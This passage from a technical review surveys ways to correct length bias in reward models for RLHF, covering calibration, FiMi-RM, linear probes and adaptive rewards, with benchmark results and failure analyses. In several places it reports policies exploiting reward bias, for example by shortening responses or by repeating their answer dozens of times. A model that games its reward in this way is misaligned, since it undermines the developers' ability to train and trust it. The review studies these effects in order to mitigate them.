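| 0.5 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 1.4 | −0.44 | 39% |

A γ below 1 suits prompts where longer answers deserve some of their higher scores. A γ above 1 reverses the length trend, so the scores favor short answers. Choosing γ requires other knowledge about the prompts or a test with labeled answers, because the trend alone can't determine the right value.

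### Results on RewardBench

The researchers calibrated 33 conventional reward models from the August 2024 RewardBench leaderboard, using the same settings for each. LOWESS alone raised the average score by 2.93 points, and the 0.001 penalty followed by LOWESS raised it by 3.11. Five models got worse with LOWESS alone and four with the combination, by about one point at most.

In exact arithmetic, adding the penalty first should make no difference. The local lines fit a linear penalty perfectly, so the trend falls by αL, and subtracting the trend adds αL back. The extra 0.18 points must therefore come from some detail of the implementation.

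Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length. The average absolute correlation across the 33 models fell from 0.29 to 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the penalty alone. A drop like this is almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured the correlation on the same scores they had used to fit the curve. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.32 to 0.04, for five other reward models, but they dispute that it shows the bias is gone.

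Calibration reversed few of the choices made by models with a weak preference for longer or shorter responses, but many of those made by strongly biased models. The fixed penalty did not adapt to the strength of a model's bias.

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret, because always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% of the time on its Chat Hard part. The overall score is the average of four parts, so a 12-point gain on Chat Hard alone would raise it by 3 points. Models with a stronger preference for long answers gained more on Chat Hard, with a correlation of 0.76.

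The 60% figure also means that the method's first assumption fails on this benchmark, because if quality were unrelated to length, always picking the shorter answer would be right about half the time. A perfect reward model would give shorter answers somewhat higher scores here, and full calibration would remove that difference.

The best strength was therefore 1.4 rather than 1, a setting that favors short answers. The researchers expected this, since they had calculated the 60% figure themselves. But it means you can't tell from RewardBench accuracy whether a correction has recovered quality or only made the scores favor shorter answers.

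The gain at γ = 1 is still real. At that strength the scores hardly depend on length, so calibration has removed a preference for long answers without adding one for short answers. But if the longer answers had been right 60% of the time, removing the same preference could have lowered accuracy.

The method works on other features too. When the researchers replaced length with a count of headers, list items and bold phrases, LOWESS raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. The two features probably overlap, since longer answers have room for more lists and headers.

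Calibration was less dependable on the 46 DPO-based rewards. LOWESS raised their average score by about 1.6 points, but the local average lowered one model's score from 71.5 to 49.9, perhaps because a plain average is sensitive to outliers.

### Ranking language models

A second test avoided RewardBench's bias toward short answers. It calibrated the eight length-biased reward models that ranked 184 language models in the earlier test of the penalty, using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the score gap between a language model's answer and a baseline answer into a probability. Each language model's win rate was its average probability across the prompts.

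Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. After calibration, one reward model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.975 with the Arena ranking of February 2024 (1 would mean identical order). Another reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.951 with the larger Arena ranking of August 2024.

Across the eight reward models, LOWESS did about as well as the length correction built into AlpacaEval. Unlike LOWESS, the AlpacaEval correction requires data on which language model wrote each answer and which prompt the answer belongs to, so it can't easily correct scores for training.

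The calibrated rankings usually agreed even better with a version of the Arena ranking that adjusts for length. This is partly expected, because both rankings have had a length effect removed. Agreement with the ordinary Arena votes is stronger evidence, because voters could favor longer responses.

The earlier test with requests for detailed or concise answers also covered calibration. It measures the normalized variation in a language model's win rate across those two requests and the normal prompt, averaged over five models. Lower values mean that the instruction affects the win rate less.

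| Correction | Average over eight reward models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.001 per character | 21.0% | 12.1% to 37.8% |
| AlpacaEval's own correction | 13.3% | 9.5% to 18.3% |
| Local average | 10.3% | 8.8% to 12.2% |
| LOWESS | 10.1% | 9.0% to 11.8% |
| Penalty, then LOWESS | 18.1% | 11.8% to 25.6% |

LOWESS and the local average had the lowest and most consistent results, without tuning for individual reward models. Adding the penalty made results much worse on AlpacaEval, although it had helped slightly on RewardBench. Some of the penalty evidently remained after calibration, and any leftover penalty is larger on AlpacaEval because answers there differ more in length.

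A lower value isn't always better, because a good judge should score an answer higher when a request for more detail makes it more useful.

The same approach can correct a judge that only compares answers in pairs. The researchers converted GPT-4's preference probabilities into score gaps by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, so an 80% preference became a gap of 1.39. They then used LOWESS to fit the gap as a function of the length difference. The corrected ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking did.

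### Fitting the trend when length and quality are related

If some answers have known quality, the fit no longer has to assume that quality and length are unrelated. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this idea for maths training in *Unlocking the Critic*. They froze a PPO value function that had learned to predict whether a response would be correct, and used its prediction as the reward score.

The average score fell steeply with length, from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the length limit. But accuracy fell about as steeply, from 92% to 14%. Ordinary calibration would have removed the whole decline as bias, and with it much of the score's usefulness.

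Li and colleagues therefore estimated the trend among responses with the same outcome. As length increased, scores still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 for correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 for incorrect ones. This decline is a better estimate of bias. They divided responses into ten groups by length and calculated an offset for each, which required 512 responses with known outcomes. Subtracting these offsets reduced the chance that a correct response outscored an incorrect one from 96% to 94%, so even this version removed some useful information.

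They also trained policies with different amounts of the correction. One run used no correction, one used the full curve, and two followed the curve up to a certain length and kept the correction constant beyond that. The strength in the table is the spread of the correction within a group of responses divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses, not γ. Accuracy is on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

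| Correction strength | Change in response length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

With no correction, the policy exploited the score's bias toward short responses. Responses grew longer under the full correction, and by the end they restated their answer 68 times on average, up from about twice. Accuracy fell from its peak in every run, and only the run at 16% correction strength finished above the starting policy. AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy between runs mean little, but the changes in length closely follow the strength of the correction.

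The full correction failed partly because the corrected scores depended on length. In the original calibration data, they still fell with length among correct responses and now rose with length among incorrect ones. An error that looks small in a fixed batch can grow once a policy trains on the scores. A KL penalty might have slowed the drift, but these runs had none.

Li and colleagues got stable training by replacing the corrected score with a reward of 1 if the score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. A policy gains nothing by pushing a score further above the threshold. In three runs of more than 300 steps, smoothed response length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Chat training rarely has a check for correctness, so it can't easily fit the length trend within each outcome or set the threshold the same way.

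### Learning the curve and retraining the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, published at the language processing conference ACL in 2026, also estimates the curve, but then retrains the reward model instead of subtracting anything. Its method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs, leaving its length bias in place.
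2. Train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. The training goal is the highest possible correlation between prediction and score.
3. Train the reward model further on the preference pairs while penalizing any correlation between its scores and the tiny network's predictions. Every eight steps, training switches between the two models, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

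LOWESS subtracts the same amount from every answer of a given length, whereas in FiMi-RM the reward model can learn to rely on other features of the answers. FiMi-RM needs the preference data and access to the reward model's weights, so it can't correct a finished model from its scores alone. Training with FiMi-RM took about 32 minutes, compared with 43 for ordinary training, because updates to the tiny network take little compute and replaced some of the reward model's own updates.

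On a dataset of short conversations, the fitted curve rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A constant per-token penalty α can't match this shape. If α is right for 50-token answers, it penalizes a 250-token answer more than a 200-token one even though the extra length barely raises the score.

The researchers compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and *ODIN*, which trains separate outputs for length and quality. The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on preference pairs, split by which answer people preferred. The last two describe the answers that each reward model picked from sets of eight.

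| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

FiMi-RM narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs from 24 points to 8. Its overall accuracy was 69.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 70.1%. That loss could be acceptable, because a bias toward length raises accuracy on this data, where the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. With a second model, Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.9% to 66.7% and cut the average answer from 179 tokens to 123.

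It is less clear that the shape of the curve produced these gains. Replacing the tiny network with a straight line, and keeping everything else the same, gave a win rate of 71.7%, only 0.9 points lower. With 805 prompts, that difference could be due to chance. The straight line also did slightly better than two other kinds of network, and much better than a polynomial, which scored 67.1%. Like the bandwidth results for LOWESS, these results suggest that a rough estimate of the trend gives most of the benefit.

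The paper doesn't compare FiMi-RM with LOWESS. It groups LOWESS with methods that assume a linear relationship, because LOWESS fits lines to nearby points. Together, though, these lines can trace a curve. A bandwidth of 1/3 might blur a sharp bend at 100 tokens, and a narrower one would follow it more closely.

FiMi-RM also helped in training. With GRPO, its length-controlled win rate over the SFT model was 67.4%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter, averaging 999 characters instead of 1,285. With DPO, the win rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary model and 57.7% for the length penalty. The GRPO test included no other length correction, so it doesn't show whether a simple penalty would have done as well. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* also tested its scores in training, using them to choose preference pairs for DPO.

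## When the fitted length trend is not the bias

Post-hoc calibration subtracts the whole trend between score and length in a batch of answers, which can include more than bias. Longer answers may really be better, or they may belong to prompts whose answers all score higher. A curve fitted to a policy's answers before training can also be wrong for the answers the policy writes afterwards.

### Longer answers that contain more

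In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why language models acting as judges prefer longer answers. They split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measured it as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

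GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with various extra instructions, then judged the results against its own ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But pasting the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, brought the win rate below 50%. So did asking for long answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers written under an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical won 70% of comparisons.

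So the judge was responding to more than length, but it may still have given detail the wrong amount of credit. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 preferred a much longer answer than people did. Entropy measures unpredictability rather than usefulness, and the experiments tested judges, not reward models.

If reward models behave similarly, a score has three parts:

r = D + I + b(L),

where D is desirability, I is the credit for information and b(L) is the undeserved bonus for length. Even if D is unrelated to length, the average score at each length contains the average of I as well as b(L). Subtracting the trend removes both. An answer then gets credit only for being more informative than other answers of its length.

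Suppose each extra token typically adds 0.002 of deserved credit and 0.001 of bias, so calibration subtracts 0.003 per token. The table shows the effect of lengthening an answer by 300 tokens.

| What the 300 tokens contain | Change in quality | Change in raw score | Change after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical detail | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Padding | 0 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

After calibration, the detailed answer correctly scores 0.6 above the padded one, but both score 0.6 too low relative to the original short answer. Setting γ to 1/3 would fix this, but the trend alone isn't enough to determine the right γ.

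Hu and colleagues avoid the problem in evaluation by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. That works for judging finished models, but a policy in training must learn which length to use, and that requires some estimate of the value of the extra length.

### One trend for many prompts

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits one curve to answers from all prompts together. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, where the trend can be different. Take two prompts with two answers each:

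| Answer | Length in tokens | Score | Score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 500 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Prompt B, longer | 600 | 3 | 0.18 |

This reward model has no length preference on either prompt. But the best-fitting line through all four points rises by about 0.0047 per token, and subtracting it puts the shorter answer ahead by 0.47 on both prompts. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, the optimal policy would produce the shorter one about 110 times as often. The subtraction also lowers the pooled correlation from 0.97 to 0, so by that measure it looks completely successful.

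For a straight line, the size of the error follows from a standard identity:

pooled slope = w · (slope between prompts) + (1 − w) · (slope within prompts).

The slope between prompts relates each prompt's average score to its average length, and w is the share of the variation in length that comes from differences between prompts. After full calibration, the slope left within prompts is

w · (slope within prompts − slope between prompts).

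In the example, w is 0.94, the slope between prompts is 0.005 and the slope within them is 0, so the correction leaves a slope of −0.0047 within prompts. The correction is right only if the two slopes are equal or all prompts have answers of the same average length.

There is little reason to expect the slopes to agree, because preference training leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant and so doesn't determine the slope between prompts. Subtracting 4 from both of prompt B's scores keeps the same preferences but changes the pooled slope to −0.0047, which reverses the correction, so calibration now favors the longer answers.

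A pooled correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much length affects choices. In *PIKA*'s data, the correlation was 0.31, but the answers the reward model chose were on average only 7.5% longer than those it rejected.

### Best-of-64 tests of calibration

Two 2026 papers, one by Fein and colleagues and one by Lamparth and colleagues, report a test of calibration under best-of-N. They give the same figures and share lead authors, so they describe a single experiment.

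A Llama model with one billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The researchers fitted LOWESS curves with γ = 1 on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and 512 GSM8K questions, then tested them on another 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions. The drop in pooled correlation mentioned in the last section was measured on the AlpacaEval test prompts, where the average across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Because these prompts were not used in the fit, the curves must have captured a real pooled trend.

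Within prompts, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. These are averages of absolute values, and the individual reward models behaved quite differently:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
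| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

Calibration worked as intended on DeBERTa, whose scores favored long answers the most. The scores of the four newer models depended little on length, and calibration made them depend on it more. Their average absolute correlation with length rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval and from 0.02 to 0.12 on GSM8K.

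The new preference was for short answers on AlpacaEval and long ones on GSM8K. By the identity above, the trend between prompts must have been higher than the trend within them on AlpacaEval, and lower on GSM8K. The GSM8K result probably arises because harder problems lead to solutions that are longer and more often wrong. Scores then fall with length across problems even if they don't among solutions to the same problem, and subtracting a falling curve gives long solutions a bonus.

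Calibration had a small effect on the selected answers. The researchers compared each reward model's picks before and after calibration using length-controlled win rates, where 50% means no change. The win rates for the calibrated picks ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, with two models significantly above 50% and two significantly below. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Nearly all of this drop came from the Allen model, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by at most 0.6 points.

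Lamparth and colleagues warn that length-controlled win rates can still shift when answer lengths change, so a loss of one or two points is weak evidence of harm. The within-prompt correlations are the stronger result.

They also kept γ at 1. Interpolating between the AlpacaEval figures suggests that the within-prompt correlation would reach zero at a γ of about 0.3 for the two Qwen-based models, 0.7 for Skywork Llama and 1.4 for DeBERTa. The Allen model already favored short answers slightly, and calibration pushed it further in that direction, so it would need a negative γ. Tuning γ for each reward model might have avoided much of the problem, but no single value suits all five.

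### Removing length inside the reward model

The alternative in these tests was a linear probe, a direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long answers from short ones. Fein and colleagues find and remove it as follows:

1. Run the reward model on long and short answers to the same prompts, and record its final internal state h for each answer.
2. Subtract the average state for short answers from the average for long ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction v.
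3. For each new answer, replace h with h − (v · h)v and compute the score from the new state.

If the layer that turns h into a score is linear, with weights u, the score falls by (v · h)(u · v). The first factor is how strongly the answer registers as long, and the second is how much that raises the score. The method can therefore correct two answers of the same length differently, which calibration can't do. Because the direction comes from answers to the same prompts, differences between prompts largely cancel out. However, the method needs access to the reward model's internals.

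In the best-of-64 tests, the researchers built the AlpacaEval probe from the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt. The average absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.103 to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Length-controlled win rates were above 50% for four of the five reward models and averaged 51.1%, versus 49.7% for calibration. Average GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

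The Allen model was again the exception on AlpacaEval. The probe moved its within-prompt correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, but the model's picks then won 46.2% of comparisons, compared with 48.7% after calibration. A correlation near zero evidently doesn't guarantee better choices. The longest and shortest answers to a prompt can also differ in quality, so the probe may have removed some information about quality from the reward.

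The maths test with padded correct answers avoids this problem, because there the probe compares concise and padded versions of the same correct solution. Each cell gives how often the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
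| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

The gap between concise and padded answers narrowed for all five models. Once DeBERTa's length preference was gone, its accuracy was slightly below chance on both kinds of answer, so it had no useful signal left.

In the controlled test, the same probe removed most of the Allen model's bias against long correct answers. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, it raised that model's pooled rank correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. A reader who used this correlation to measure length bias would conclude that the probe had made it worse. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

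These results come from the team that designed the probe, which also ran the calibration it was competing with.

A simpler fix would keep calibration and change only the fit. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting leaves just the trend within prompts. In the example with prompts A and B, that trend is flat, so calibration would not change the scores. Best-of-N and GRPO already sample several answers to each prompt, so the fit would need no extra data. Lamparth and colleagues recommend centering a correction on each prompt, but did not include this in their best-of-64 test. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* standardizes scores and lengths for each prompt, but to compare finished models. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a within-prompt fit selects better answers or trains better policies.

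### Gains on some pairs, losses on others

A correction can also raise accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better by lowering it on pairs where the longer answer is better. The April 2026 paper *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* checked for this tradeoff by splitting RewardBench pairs by whether the shorter or longer answer was correct. It tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, LOWESS calibration and its own method, CIRM, on two reward models.

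| Reward model | Correction | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| | penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| | calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| | CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| GRM | none | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| | penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| | calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| | CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |

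On FsfairX, which favored long answers, the penalty and calibration each lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on one kind of pair and raised it by 7 or 8 on the other. GRM had almost no length preference here, and the penalty only traded accuracy on one kind of pair for accuracy on the other.

Calibration had the opposite effect on GRM, helping where the longer answer was better. This is probably because correct answers on RewardBench tend to be shorter, so the scores of a reward model with little length bias fall as answers get longer.

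The trade-off was much larger on RM-Bench. The more appealing style, such as greater length or more formatting, belongs to the better answer in the benchmark's Easy pairs and to the worse answer in its Hard pairs.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
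| GRM | none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

A loss on Easy pairs is not a fault in itself, because some of the original accuracy there came from the bias. Suppose the better answer's true lead is half a standard deviation of the reward model's errors, and style adds another half on Easy pairs and subtracts half on Hard ones. Accuracy is then 84% on Easy pairs and 50% on Hard ones. Removing the bias perfectly gives 69% on both, which raises the average by only 2 points. Calibration changed GRM's accuracy in almost exactly this way.

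On FsfairX, the correction went too far. Accuracy on Hard pairs ended up 20 points higher than on Easy pairs, so the reward model now favored the plainer answer, and overall accuracy didn't improve. The penalty corrected less and gave a better overall result on that model.

CIRM finds individual neurons whose activity tracks length or one of four other features (paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text) and holds them at their median values. It edits less than 2% of the neurons. It avoided the large losses but changed very little. On FsfairX, accuracy where the shorter answer was better rose by 0.1 points, and accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The researchers had also tuned CIRM on 500 RewardBench examples, while the penalty and calibration used their published settings. This is thin evidence that a correction can remove a strong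 length bias without a trade-off.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers used the scores to choose DPO training pairs. Across two reward models and two language models, the penalty and calibration raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight runs and lowered the raw win rate in seven. With FsfairX and a Llama policy, for example, calibration raised the length-controlled rate from 37.8% to 43.1%, lowered the raw rate from 49.7% to 47.1%, and made answers 19% shorter. The raw rates could have fallen because the answers lost content or because of the judge's bias toward longer answers.

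### When the policy leaves the fitted lengths

A length curve describes the answers of one policy. Training changes that policy, and it favors answers whose corrected scores are too high.

In the September 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which used a frozen value function as the reward for maths training, the policy moved away from the data used to fit the length curve. As the last section described, responses became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the full correction. The researchers had fitted the curve only to responses that finished within the 5,120-token limit. With the full correction, the share of responses that finished within that limit fell from 36% at step 80 to 2% at step 250. Over the same period, the chance that the value function scored a correct response above an incorrect one fell from 97% to 93%. That chance did not decline significantly in the other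 runs the researchers checked.

Switching to advantages computed within each group, as in GRPO, sped up the drift. More than 90% of responses hit the limit by step 150, compared with step 231 before the switch. Dividing by the group's standard deviation increased the correction's share of the advantage.

Even a change in the length limit required a different correction. After lowering the limit to 4,096 tokens and refitting the curve, the researchers had to multiply the new curve by 1.7 to make long and short responses with the same outcome score alike.

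The four runs in the main comparison lasted between 87 and 257 steps, so the sizes of their changes in response length are not directly comparable. It is harder to explain by step count why responses got longer in some runs and shorter in others, especially since an earlier run with uncorrected scores shortened responses by 73% within 100 steps.

These scores came from a value function that had learned to predict whether a maths answer would pass an automatic check, not which answer people would prefer. It was biased against long responses, while preference rewards have more often favored them. With a typical preference reward, the length changes should therefore be the opposite, with answers growing longer without a correction and shorter when the correction is too strong.

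The researchers fitted the trend separately for correct and incorrect responses, but they pooled responses from different problems, and about 90% of the variation in the scores was between problems. Some of the fitted trend may therefore have reflected problem difficulty. There was also real bias to correct, since score and length had a correlation of −0.43 among responses to the same problem with the same outcome.

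Checking the corrected scores on a fixed batch can't rule out such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that share a reward model, correction and test batch and differ only in the starting policy. Every statistic computed on the batch is identical across the four cases, even if the true rewards are known. Training improves the policy cleanly in one case, and in another it improves the policy but strengthens a different bias. In the remaining two it makes the policy worse, in one by overcorrecting and in the other by shifting to another bias, as happened in their GRPO run with a length penalty.

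They recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short training run, from at least two different starting policies. If the corrected scores give worse results than the originals, repeating the test with γ between 0 and 1 helps explain why. If some intermediate value gives better results than the original scores, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the trend the correction removed contained information about quality.

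## Over-correction toward terse answers

A length correction goes too far when it makes a short, worse answer score above a longer, better one. Shorter answers alone are not a problem. If a policy gives the same information in 150 tokens instead of 250, the correction has worked.

### A test on pairs of answers

Suppose the longer of two answers to a prompt is better by Δq and has ΔL more tokens. If the reward score contains a bias of b per token and the correction subtracts α per token, the longer answer leads by

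Δq − (α − b)ΔL.

As long as α is no larger than b, the longer, better answer scores higher. If α is larger, the shorter, worse answer scores higher whenever Δq is less than (α − b)ΔL. For example, if α exceeds b by 0.003 and the answers differ by 200 tokens, this happens for every quality lead below 0.6. The further α rises above b, the larger the differences in quality that the penalty can reverse.

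Raising α until scores no longer correlate with length can over-correct. This target is tempting because nobody observes Δq or b directly. Suppose two prompts each have a short answer and a better one that is 200 tokens longer, and the reward model adds a bias of 0.002 per token.

| | Longer answer's true lead | Lead in the raw score | Lead with α = 0.002 | Lead with α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
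| Prompt A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Prompt B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

An α of 0.002 removes exactly the length bias, but the scores still rise with length because the longer answers are better. Reducing the correlation between score and length to zero requires an α of 0.005. At that value, the longer answer still wins by 0.4 on one prompt, but the shorter, worse answer wins by 0.4 on prompt A. Unlike the pooled-trend error in the last section, this error occurs even though the correction compares only answers to the same prompt.

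### Adapting the correction to the prompt

Bu and colleagues found the same problem in real preference data. They compared four reward models: an ordinary one trained on WebGPT, one trained on length-balanced data, one trained with *ODIN*, and one trained with their adaptive method. The table splits accuracy by which answer people preferred.

| Reward model | Score-length correlation | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs |
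|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 81% | 36% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 56% | 63% | 59.1% |
| *ODIN* | −0.07 | 55% | 61% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 70% | 53% | 63.2% |

The last three reward models all have correlations with length near zero, but their accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer ranges from 55% to 70%. The ordinary model scored 81%, but it got many of those pairs right just by favoring length, so some of the drop doesn't reflect worse judgment of quality. However, the balanced and *ODIN* models are less accurate on these pairs than on the others, which suggests that they wrongly favor the shorter answer more often than the longer one.

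The adaptive method gives the reward model three outputs: a quality score q, a length score ℓ, and a weight w that depends only on the prompt. The final score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Training discourages correlation with length in the quality score q and encourages it in the length score ℓ. *ODIN* also learns separate quality and length scores, but it discards the length score. Here, the weight w can include ℓ for prompts that call for detail and exclude it for prompts that call for a quick fact. This resembles post-hoc calibration with a different γ for each prompt, but it requires retraining the reward model.

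Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. Average length was 198 tokens for the SFT model and 261 for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The balanced reward model produced answers of only 125 tokens, compared with 206 for *ODIN* and 228 for the adaptive method. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those from the ordinary reward model's policy:

| Reward model used in training | Length-sensitive prompts: won / lost | Length-neutral prompts: won / lost |
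|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 20% / 56% | 30% / 34% |
| *ODIN* | 26% / 40% | 30% / 22% |
| Adaptive | 40% / 30% | 34% / 26% |

The terse policy did far worse where people had preferred longer answers. A judge's bias toward longer answers could explain part of that result, but it can't explain the adaptive policy's wins, because that policy's answers were also shorter than the ones they were compared with.

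Evidence for the adaptive method is weaker outside this setup. Across five combinations of dataset and base model, it was more accurate than both other corrections every time, but more accurate than the ordinary reward model only twice. On technical questions from Stack, for example, its accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary model.

### Reward models that already underrate long answers

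A length penalty makes sense only if scores favor length too much. In the padded-answer maths test described earlier, four of Fein and colleagues' five reward models had the opposite problem, since padding a correct answer made them more likely to rank it below an incorrect one. The Allen model ranked the padded answer below the incorrect one in 44% of cases, and by the pairwise test its scores were over-corrected even without a length penalty.

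A reward model can reasonably prefer a concise correct answer to a padded one, but it errs if it ranks the padded correct answer below a wrong one.

A standard penalty would make this worse. The padded answers averaged 293 words more than the incorrect ones, or roughly 1,760 characters. At 0.001 per character, the penalty would lower the padded answer's score by about 1.8 points relative to the wrong answer's. A correct answer that led by 1 point would trail by about 0.8 after the penalty. Because the padded answer is almost always longer, the penalty could make correct rankings wrong but would hardly ever fix wrong ones. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not from a training run.

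Reversing the sign of α for these reward models is also risky. The Skywork Llama model underrated long correct maths answers, but its scores rose slightly with length on general instructions (within-prompt correlation of 0.13). The correct sign may therefore depend on the kind of prompt.

### A penalty that lowered factual accuracy

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported experiments combining a length penalty with this same Skywork Llama reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and β was 0.02. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (α = 0, 0.04 or 0.08 per token). They ran each version with four random seeds.

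| Measure | Before training | α = 0 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (written answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions, and the model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between that stated confidence and accuracy. With the larger penalty, the model was right 41% of the time, but its stated confidence was 84%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

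Training without a penalty left these measures almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. The changes at α = 0.08 are statistically significant, although the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide (29% to 52%). At α = 0.04, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be noise.

Both penalties were large. Fein and colleagues found that, on a general benchmark, a reward model from the same Skywork family scored preferred answers an average of 3.7 points above rejected ones. At α = 0.08, 46 extra tokens cancel that lead. There was also little length growth to correct, since training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, although the 256-token cap may have limited length too.

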